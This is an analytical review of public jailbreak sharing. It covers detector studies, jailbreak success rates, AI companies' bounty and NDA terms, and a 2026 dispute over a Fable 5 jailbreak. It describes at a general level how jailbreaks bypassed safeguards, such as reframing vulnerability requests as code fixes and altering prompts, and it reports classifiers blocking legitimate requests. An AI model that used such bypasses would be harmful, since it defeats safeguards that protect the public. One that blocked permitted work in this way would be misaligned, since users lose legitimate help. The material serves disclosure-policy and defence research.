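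Piet and colleagues combined these simulated uses with jailbreaks from the collection Shen's team had released, and added 19,650 harmless prompts from real conversations. They trained a detector on the first month of the data and left it unchanged. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5% because jailbreaks had changed.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on that week's new prompts, labelled by the detector's current version. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. Retraining it every week on human labels did no better.

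These results probably overstate how well the detector works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were drawn repeatedly from the 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, with a different harmful question inserted each time. A detector that has learned a popular prompt will presumably recognise it with a new question attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not change their wording to evade the detector, although Shen and colleagues had found that changing a few words made many of the jailbreaks they tested work again.

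Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. It might also miss a hoarded jailbreak that worked in a new way.

The team's second method for such cases began when a model gave a harmful answer. The software replaced the user's question with ten other harmful questions and checked whether the model answered those as well. This method caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. A developer can therefore sometimes discover an unposted jailbreak once somebody uses it on the developer's own servers.

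The weekly retraining used prompts as users would send them, and a developer sees its users' prompts whether or not anyone discusses them on Reddit. This bears on the claim that public posts help defenders. Developers often lack reliable labels for these prompts, however. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, with three false alarms per thousand harmless prompts. With human labels every week, it caught 99.8%.

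Public posts tagged "Jailbreak" come already labelled, so they should help most when a developer has few labelled examples. But the tags are often wrong for this purpose, and somebody has to sort the posts before they are much use for training. After removing duplicates, Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the released collection, which holds more prompts than the 1,405 in Shen's published analysis. Only about a third were universal jailbreaks. They discarded another 1,036 as role-play scenarios written for a single purpose, often to get a model to write explicit stories.

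### Low success rates in 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) covers more recent material. From January to May 2025, the researchers' software monitored English-language posts on Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums, selecting posts by keyword and then using a language model to judge their relevance. The researchers tested the resulting 198 distinct prompts on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

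| Source | Prompts | Share of prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |

Gasmi and colleagues say Discord accounts for 42.9% of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but their data can't establish this because they took a single snapshot and did not track prompts across platforms. A jailbreak they found on Discord may have appeared on Reddit earlier. The shares also depend on which servers and forums they chose to watch. The breakdown omits X, although the team monitored it and some of the best-known jailbreakers post there.

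The success rates need even more care because the researchers applied 71 alterations to every prompt, including translations, encodings and changes of framing, and averaged the results. Some alterations probably spoiled jailbreaks that had worked, so the 2.8% for Discord is not the chance that a jailbreak copied from Discord will work.

Models refused 52.9% of the time and produced clearly harmful content 2.0% of the time, and 0.2% of attempts ended in technical errors. The researchers classed the remaining 44.9% as "neutral", a category that included partial compliance as well as ambiguous answers, and counted none of these replies as successes. If one neutral reply in twenty gave an attacker something useful, the true success rate would be about 4%, double the reported figure.

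Keyword filters sorted the clear cases, and people reviewed the ambiguous ones. Three reviewers agreed fairly well on a sample of neutral replies, but the sample included only 2,000 of nearly 90,000. Agreement that a reply was neutral also doesn't show that it was harmless.

Testing 198 prompts with 71 alterations on nine models should take about 126,500 attempts. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 prompts before removing duplicates. They may therefore have tested the duplicates too, which would give reposted jailbreaks extra weight in the averages.

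The same arithmetic may explain why success rates in another part of Gasmi and colleagues' analysis are far above the overall 2.0%, at 11.3% for prompts they rated low-risk and 16.9% for those they rated moderate-risk. That part covers 22,152 cases, exactly one-ninth of the total. A prompt may have counted as successful there if it worked on at least one of the nine models, but they don't say so.

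The ranking of platforms is also less certain than the study's narrow margins of error suggest. Those margins seem to be calculated as if every attempt were independent, but hundreds of attempts used the same prompt, and a few unusually good prompts could have put Discord ahead. Gasmi and colleagues describe the differences between platforms as modest.

The 68.5% success rate in Shen's data and the 2.8% rate here aren't directly comparable, because the first came from an older model answering questions that included legal advice, and the second came from altered prompts under a stricter definition of success. Safeguards probably improved, but these two studies can't show by how much. An attacker can also try dozens of jailbreaks and keep the best instead of relying on an average one. Emotional appeals, the most effective alteration in the second study, succeeded 11.2% of the time on the weakest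 model.

### Conversation logs and the data of 2026

Conversation logs provide separate evidence because they record what people typed to a chatbot instead of what they posted about it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from public collections, including some from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the one large collection that the researchers could follow over time, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before.

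Creo and colleagues conclude that most users can't exceed a certain level of sophistication, and that publishing more advanced attacks could let them use methods they couldn't devise themselves. This is a reasonable argument against full disclosure of difficult jailbreaks, but the study supports it only weakly. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful when both the user's message and the model's reply scored as toxic. This measure would count an exchange of insults but might miss a polite request for weapon instructions that the model answered helpfully.

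Newer jailbreak datasets often contain less information about communities. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) introduces 114,000 jailbreaks generated from 125 starting prompts in existing research datasets. Such a collection is good for testing safeguards, but it contains no record of who posted what, or when. Reddit's ban on its main jailbreaking forum has probably also made new observational studies harder.

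Two studies from 2026 looked at communities, though neither set out to measure how jailbreaks spread. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that criminals mostly used mainstream AI products, and that people had overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching newcomers to hack. They also found encouraging signs that guardrails were limiting some new harms. If they are right, a public jailbreak matters less to a typical novice hacker than the scripts and contacts already available on these forums.

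*It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a 4chan thread devoted to making sexual images of real people without their consent. Members prominently discussed jailbroken general-purpose models, alongside altered models that anyone could download. This is also public sharing, since anyone can read the thread, but the members want the images and have no interest in improving safeguards. A dataset that counts every public jailbreak as community red teaming would include theirs.

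### Who gains from a public post

In 2023, people with no skill of their own could copy a jailbreak prompt from Reddit and use it for months. The 2025 figures suggest that a randomly chosen public prompt had become much less reliable, but they are too uncertain to rule out a few very effective ones.

Publication also helped developers, at least compared with users keeping jailbreaks private. A public post gives developers a labelled example that they would not get from a closed Discord channel. The Anarchy prompts spread slowly, and obscure jailbreaks survived slightly better than well-known ones. Both findings fit the idea that publicity makes a jailbreak stop working sooner.

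Immediate publication is harder to defend when compared with coordinated disclosure, because a private report gives the developer the same text for training. The extra defensive benefit of publishing goes to rival developers and academics who received no report. Piet and colleagues, for example, built their detector from jailbreaks on public sites, but they collected them long after they were posted, so an embargo would hardly have affected their work.

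None of the three studies compares published jailbreaks with privately reported ones, or tracks how many people copied a post and what they used it for. The studies also leave out private channels, which could bias their results in either direction. If skilled attackers keep their best work to themselves, public prompts make safeguards look stronger than they are. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that attackers do this, because no prompt in their collection scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale. But severe jailbreaks may instead have been rare everywhere, and a search of public forums can't show which explanation is right.

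Developers are in a much better position to find out. If they have kept users' prompts, they could check when each jailbreak first appeared on their servers, when somebody posted it, and how much its use rose afterwards. If many accounts were already using a jailbreak before the post, that would support the claim that attackers find jailbreaks anyway. A sharp rise on the day of the post would suggest that publication gave it to people who didn't have it before.

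## How AI developers treat published jailbreaks

Whether a hobbyist has somewhere to report a jailbreak depends on the company and on what the jailbreak unlocks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information, but only under an NDA. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone, but doesn't pay for them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties.

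Even these limited programmes are fairly new. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. OpenAI's bounty terms, in a copy from July 2024, ruled out payment for "model related issues" and directed people to report them through a feedback form, but promised safe harbour for research on them.

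### What each company accepts

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the reporting routes at all five companies. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for many developers. The table combines their comparison with the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Their account is the only source for the entries on Meta and SpaceXAI and for the conditions of Anthropic's cyber channel.

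| Company and subject | Jailbreaks in scope? | Where to report | NDA | Later publication | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal ones | Private programme, by application | Yes | Only with consent | $50,000, less for partial success |
| OpenAI, other subjects (March 2026) | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Public bounty, for the exceptions | None stated | Not stated | Case by case |
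| Anthropic, biology (March 2026) | Universal ones | Private programme, by application | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber, Fable 5 only (August 2026) | Yes | HackerOne, open to anyone | No | Yes, at a time agreed with Anthropic | None |
| Google (August 2026) | No | Feedback buttons and a legal form | – | – | None |
| Meta (August 2026) | No | No dedicated route | – | – | None |
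| SpaceXAI (August 2026) | No | An email address | – | – | None |

A dash means that the company has no jailbreak programme that could set such terms.

The current terms of Anthropic's biology programme mention only biological threats, and OpenAI's mention only biological risks. To qualify, someone whose jailbreak produced instructions for a nerve agent would have to show that it also answered the biology questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes more broadly, as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* did invite universal jailbreaks across that range, for up to $25,000.

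OpenAI's rules for other subjects are harder to understand. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for particular harms. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. It will not consider jailbreaks that only make the model rude or get it to reveal information that is easy to find with a search engine.

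Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, similarly exclude harmful uses of AI that are already possible with other tools. Both companies sensibly consider whether a jailbreak makes new harm possible before they pay for it. But many people who find jailbreaks can't judge this, particularly in biology, where an amateur may not know whether an answer is correct, let alone new.

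Mara's invented jailbreak, which gets a chatbot to write fraud letters, would fit badly in almost every programme. The biology programmes wouldn't cover it. Anthropic's cyber channel probably wouldn't either, because Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware among the subjects outside its cyber classifiers. OpenAI might accept that fraud harms people directly, but a jailbreak that only retraining can fix doesn't really have a discrete remedy. Most jailbreaks that people share on forums are probably more like Mara's than like anything a bounty covers.

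### Anthropic's two channels

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of its bounty for biology jailbreaks. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. They receive a set of harmful biological questions, free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with its current classifiers, and permission to attack this system. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades the answers with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

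In return, participants sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

The cyber channel opened at the start of July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after a suspension prompted by a US government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit a jailbreak there without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects. These terms are much closer to coordinated disclosure.

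They also resemble Anthropic's terms for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them to coordinate the timing and not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic has given written notice. A researcher who never gets that notice cannot publish without breaking the policy, whereas CERT/CC's 45-day rule sets a date whether or not the vendor cooperates. If Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks in the same way, the right to publish will depend on how promptly it gives notice.

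Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. After the government's intervention, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks credibly. Anthropic announced the channel in the same post as the end of the government's restrictions, which supports their view.

Anthropic argues that publishing software vulnerabilities usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Publishing dangerous biological information doesn't enable a comparable fix, so Anthropic has good reason to keep the test questions and the model's answers secret.

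Secrecy about a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed is harder to defend. A few changed words may revive the jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023. Although that is a reason to withhold the prompt permanently, it isn't much of a reason to stop the finder from saying, six months later, that a universal jailbreak existed and how many weeks Anthropic took to block it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that, without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher could sell a jailbreak on a black market instead of reporting it. The cyber channel is legitimate but unpaid, while the biology programme pays but requires participants to stay silent. None of the five companies offers a definite reward for jailbreaks and also lets researchers publish them later.

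### OpenAI's biology bounty and its NDA

OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty on 23 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI might give smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI invited biology red-teamers from a vetted list and also reviewed new applications. An NDA covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

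On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to run their programmes all year instead of for a month or two, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing so for biology. OpenAI kept the NDA, which is the more serious obstacle.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was largely critical. Commenters objected that the NDA silenced participants and left them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One wrote that the work matched their interests, but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objected to such NDAs in general, asking why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what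 was wrong with it, especially when payment was uncertain.

The original terms give some support to the complaint about rejected submissions. Only the first universal jailbreak earned the full $25,000. A participant who found a different one a day later was not guaranteed any money, but still had to keep quiet about it. The company whose safeguards were being tested was also the only judge of whether a jailbreak succeeded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, since they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing.

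Critics of the NDAs accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a biology jailbreak that became public before OpenAI blocked it. They object to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

Commenters also complained that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. This gap affects more people than the NDA does, and it extends beyond biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. OpenAI's public bounty excluded jailbreaks, so whoever found this one would have needed an exception, a private campaign or a personal contact to report it. Anyone could report a similar jailbreak in Fable 5 through Anthropic's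 cyber channel.

An NDA may also prevent a finder from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous under both companies' terms, but Anthropic's seem to plainly prohibit revealing jailbreaks outside its programme. The developers can pass on the warning themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about such flaws, though outsiders can't tell how often they do.

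### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for flaws in them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* put the maximum reward at $30,000. The programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, though Google still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying it excludes them because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

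They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports this. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks from the government's order to produce a classifier that blocked a reported technique more than 99% of the time. Experiments by Piet and colleagues suggest a limit to such repairs, because their retrained detector missed most attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

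Google may therefore be right that making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general takes years, but a company can block individual jailbreaks in the meantime. Google could also accept detailed reports without paying for them, so the difficulty of a permanent fix has little bearing on whether it should accept them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting methods inside Google's products. A user can click a thumbs-down button and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the complaint. Google also has a separate legal form, where it asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Neither lets the user describe the jailbreak method, so Google would receive a complaint about one bad answer without the information its engineers would need.

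SpaceXAI excludes model issues from its bounty but provides an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

This is one person's account of one email, and it doesn't show that SpaceXAI ignored the report, since staff may have read it and changed the model without replying. But *AI Security Leaderboard* found numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 in 2026, so the company hadn't solved the general problem of jailbreaks. A finder who gets no answer also can't tell whether waiting to publish will protect anyone.

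Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits, since a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, but have no evidence that a developer left a jailbreak report unanswered for this reason. Ignoring a report may not protect a company much, since the finder keeps a copy and the automated reply confirms that the email arrived.

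They also point to the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, which gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades cover much more than disclosure. Google got the same grade as Anthropic even though it has no jailbreak programme, so the grades are a weak measure of how well a company handles reports.

### How developers block a jailbreak

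A developer may notice a jailbreak before anyone posts it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it used classifiers to block dangerous exchanges as they happened, and more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI also combines real-time classifiers with offline detection. *Path to Astra* describes classifiers that OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 to read signals inside the model. It also describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, intended to help OpenAI's safeguards cover more of them.

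When somebody posts a jailbreak, the developer has to confirm that it works, which is easier if the post includes the prompt. The developer can then train a classifier to recognise the technique, or retrain the model to refuse. A classifier is usually quicker to change because the main model can stay as it is.

Anthropic described one such repair in unusual detail, although it followed a report by Amazon researchers, not a public post. The researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

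The figure of more than 99% is Anthropic's own and applies only to the technique in the report. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The case also can't show how quickly Anthropic would repair a jailbreak under ordinary conditions. The company could not sell access to Fable 5 while it was offline, which must have made the repair very urgent.

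The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but also blocks legitimate ones. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic says the classifier blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, although the company doesn't consider them very concerning.

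A cautious classifier can block many legitimate requests. In August 2026, Anthropic retuned a separate set of safeguards for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users had been losing access to the better model for everyday questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic evidently decided that it could safely answer most of these questions with the better model.

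Publishing a jailbreak can make models safer, but it can also make them less useful. If a developer responds by widening its classifier, many people who have never tried a jailbreak get worse answers, and some of them may then look for one to get ordinary work done. A private report can have the same result, but a public post leaves the developer less time to find a narrow fix and may therefore lead to a crude one.

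Changing the main model may avoid some of this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the result. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse may come mostly from a few effective jailbreaks. If so, the average understates the danger of a public post, because attackers can learn from it exactly which jailbreaks still work.

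### Contests, bans and jobs

Developers can also hold a public contest, which gives jailbreakers permission, an audience and sometimes money. Anthropic held one in early 2025 to test new classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with different jailbreaks.

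According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one the judges considered borderline universal, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000, $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined. It paid for a borderline case, so at least in this contest it doesn't seem to have graded harshly to save money or avoid embarrassment.

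One of the disputes around this challenge was over Pliny's demand that the resulting data be open. Meeting that demand in full would be awkward, because the data would presumably include jailbreaks that had recently worked against the new classifiers. But Anthropic's current bounty terms support his underlying complaint. They let Anthropic publish what participants submit but forbid participants to publish it themselves, so the public learns of a failure only when Anthropic wants it to. Pliny leads BT6, a collective that has 28 members according to Latent Space. If they keep to their rule about open data, neither company's biology programme can recruit them.

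A hobbyist who looks for jailbreaks outside a contest or bounty may lose their account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbour may not apply when a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. OpenAI suspends and bans accounts, and its public bounty rewards people who find ways to evade these measures. It is also more conservative with accounts it judges higher risk. A hobbyist who emails OpenAI about a jailbreak therefore admits to a violation, while an anonymous post on X reveals much less about whose account was used.

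Forum operators also penalize jailbreaking. Reddit banned its main jailbreaking forum, and X announced a rule against jailbreaking. Bans like Reddit's make jailbreaks harder for beginners to find, but they also remove public posts that developers can read and use. Some members will probably move to closed Discord channels.

Developers have treated some successful jailbreakers much better. Anthropic worked with Tagliabue and later employed Albert. An ambitious student may notice that Albert had a public record of jailbreaks, which no one can build by reporting jailbreaks under an indefinite NDA.

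### Whether these rules encourage publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks have two bad options, staying silent under an NDA or publishing on X, and that many choose to publish. They don't say how many people wanted to report privately but published because they couldn't. People were already posting jailbreaks by December 2022, well before any company paid for them or asked for an NDA, so NDAs can't have started the practice. People who post for fun or attention would probably continue even if companies offered better terms.

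The current rules give a person who can defeat the biology safeguards a strong reason not to publish. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI's original terms gave the full reward only to the first. Posting one on X could cost its finder $35,000 or $50,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that software flaws can earn more, but $50,000 is still a lot for a prompt. Publishing these jailbreaks could also do the most damage, so the companies are right to offer money for them.

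The rules give everyone else much less reason to hold back a jailbreak. Somebody who finds an ordinary one loses no reward by posting it, and at most companies gains nothing by reporting it. The same is true of an applicant whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns down, even one with a dangerous biology jailbreak. These people can still email the company and wait, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team. Even Gleave, who runs an organisation that tests models for these developers, found that they disputed the severity of findings and wouldn't guarantee to act, so an unknown hobbyist will probably do no better.

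A finder who mainly wants a quick fix may also have a reason to publish. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a higher score to jailbreaks that are already public, and Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. This makes sense for a company with limited staff, because more people can use a public jailbreak. But it also means that a hobbyist who has waited three weeks for a reply can raise the score by posting the prompt.

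## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the jailbreak withheld in July 2026

Companies usually decide how to respond to a jailbreak, but in June 2026 the US government intervened over one, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers. Six weeks later Pliny, who had posted jailbreaks openly for years, said he was withholding one because he feared more bans. If the suspension changed his mind, regulation can influence even someone committed to publishing jailbreaks. Some accounts confuse the jailbreak he withheld with the one that led to the suspension, which wasn't his.

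### The disputed claim of 10 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards were needed to keep the public from misusing the same abilities.

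On 10 June, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he said he had used multi-agent prompting, and that he posted screenshots of the results. He also released what he said was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The system prompt is poor evidence of a jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them.

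Anthropic replied that Pliny had got past only the model's conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and had not disabled the classifiers, which run separately from the model. It said that some of his outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought had produced the non-Fable outputs. If it was Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier blocks a request, the classifiers may have been working as intended.

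Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. This is better evidence than screenshots because Anthropic can search its own logs, but nobody outside the company can check the search. Pliny's post is evidence that he overcame some refusals, but not that he defeated the safeguards against serious misuse.

### How the Amazon report reached the government

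Amazon researchers had run the test that Moussouris described, in which Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix it. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone. It was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

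The government's export control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

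The order did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and on 30 June it identified this as the Amazon researchers' report.

The administration's side gave a similar account of the trigger. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about nearly everything else, so their agreement here is fairly strong evidence that the trigger was a report to the government, not a public post.

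Neither Anthropic nor the published accounts of Sacks's post give Pliny's jailbreak any role in the suspension, although 0DIN calls his "viral jailbreak" the proximate cause. The mistake is understandable, because Pliny had posted only two days before the order. Officials may have seen his post, and it may have made them more worried about Fable 5.

The suspension followed a report that nobody had posted publicly. It is therefore not an example of immediate publication having drastic consequences, though it would be if 0DIN were right. Amazon's position probably mattered a great deal, because few people who find jailbreaks work for a company whose chief executive can call the White House.

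### A flaw or ordinary defensive work

Sacks's most serious charge was that Anthropic had refused to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

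Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. In its two posts about the suspension, Anthropic doesn't say whether Amodei rejected such a request. It says the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw its model because it saw no serious flaw, and officials who did see one may have called that a refusal to fix it.

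Anthropic tested its view by giving the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results suggest that the capability gain was close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show how much the technique could have achieved on harder code. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, as Kahn points out, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws in software he wants to break into. If Fable 5 can find flaws that weaker models miss, asking it to fix harder code might have exposed some of them. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos,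 but it doesn't describe trying harder examples. The government could reasonably have worried about this, though it published no evidence that it had tested this either.

Moussouris, the specialist in vulnerability disclosure, thought there was no jailbreak to fix. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she posted on 14 June, that Anthropic couldn't block what the researchers had done without making the model worse at repairing software. She added that US export controls would not apply to foreign or open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 within months.

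The researchers' patch-testing scripts may be much the same as the exploit demonstration Anthropic describes, because one way to check a patch is to run the attack it should stop. A White House official could therefore see a weapon in a short program that a defender would consider routine testing.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose whom to ask, and she had long opposed broad export controls on security tools. Her description of the experiment is detailed and fits Anthropic's account, but no independent expert has published a second assessment of the report.

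Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws or writing exploits, and that AI systems had been doing both at superhuman levels since 2025. They know the field well, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The number of signatures is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon had found.

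Other motives may have influenced the government. According to Tom's Hardware, an unnamed person told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, although Sacks denied that the government's action was connected to its earlier disputes with the company. An unnamed source told Axios that the decision to consult Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", had made matters worse. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the controls were based on objective security concerns at all.

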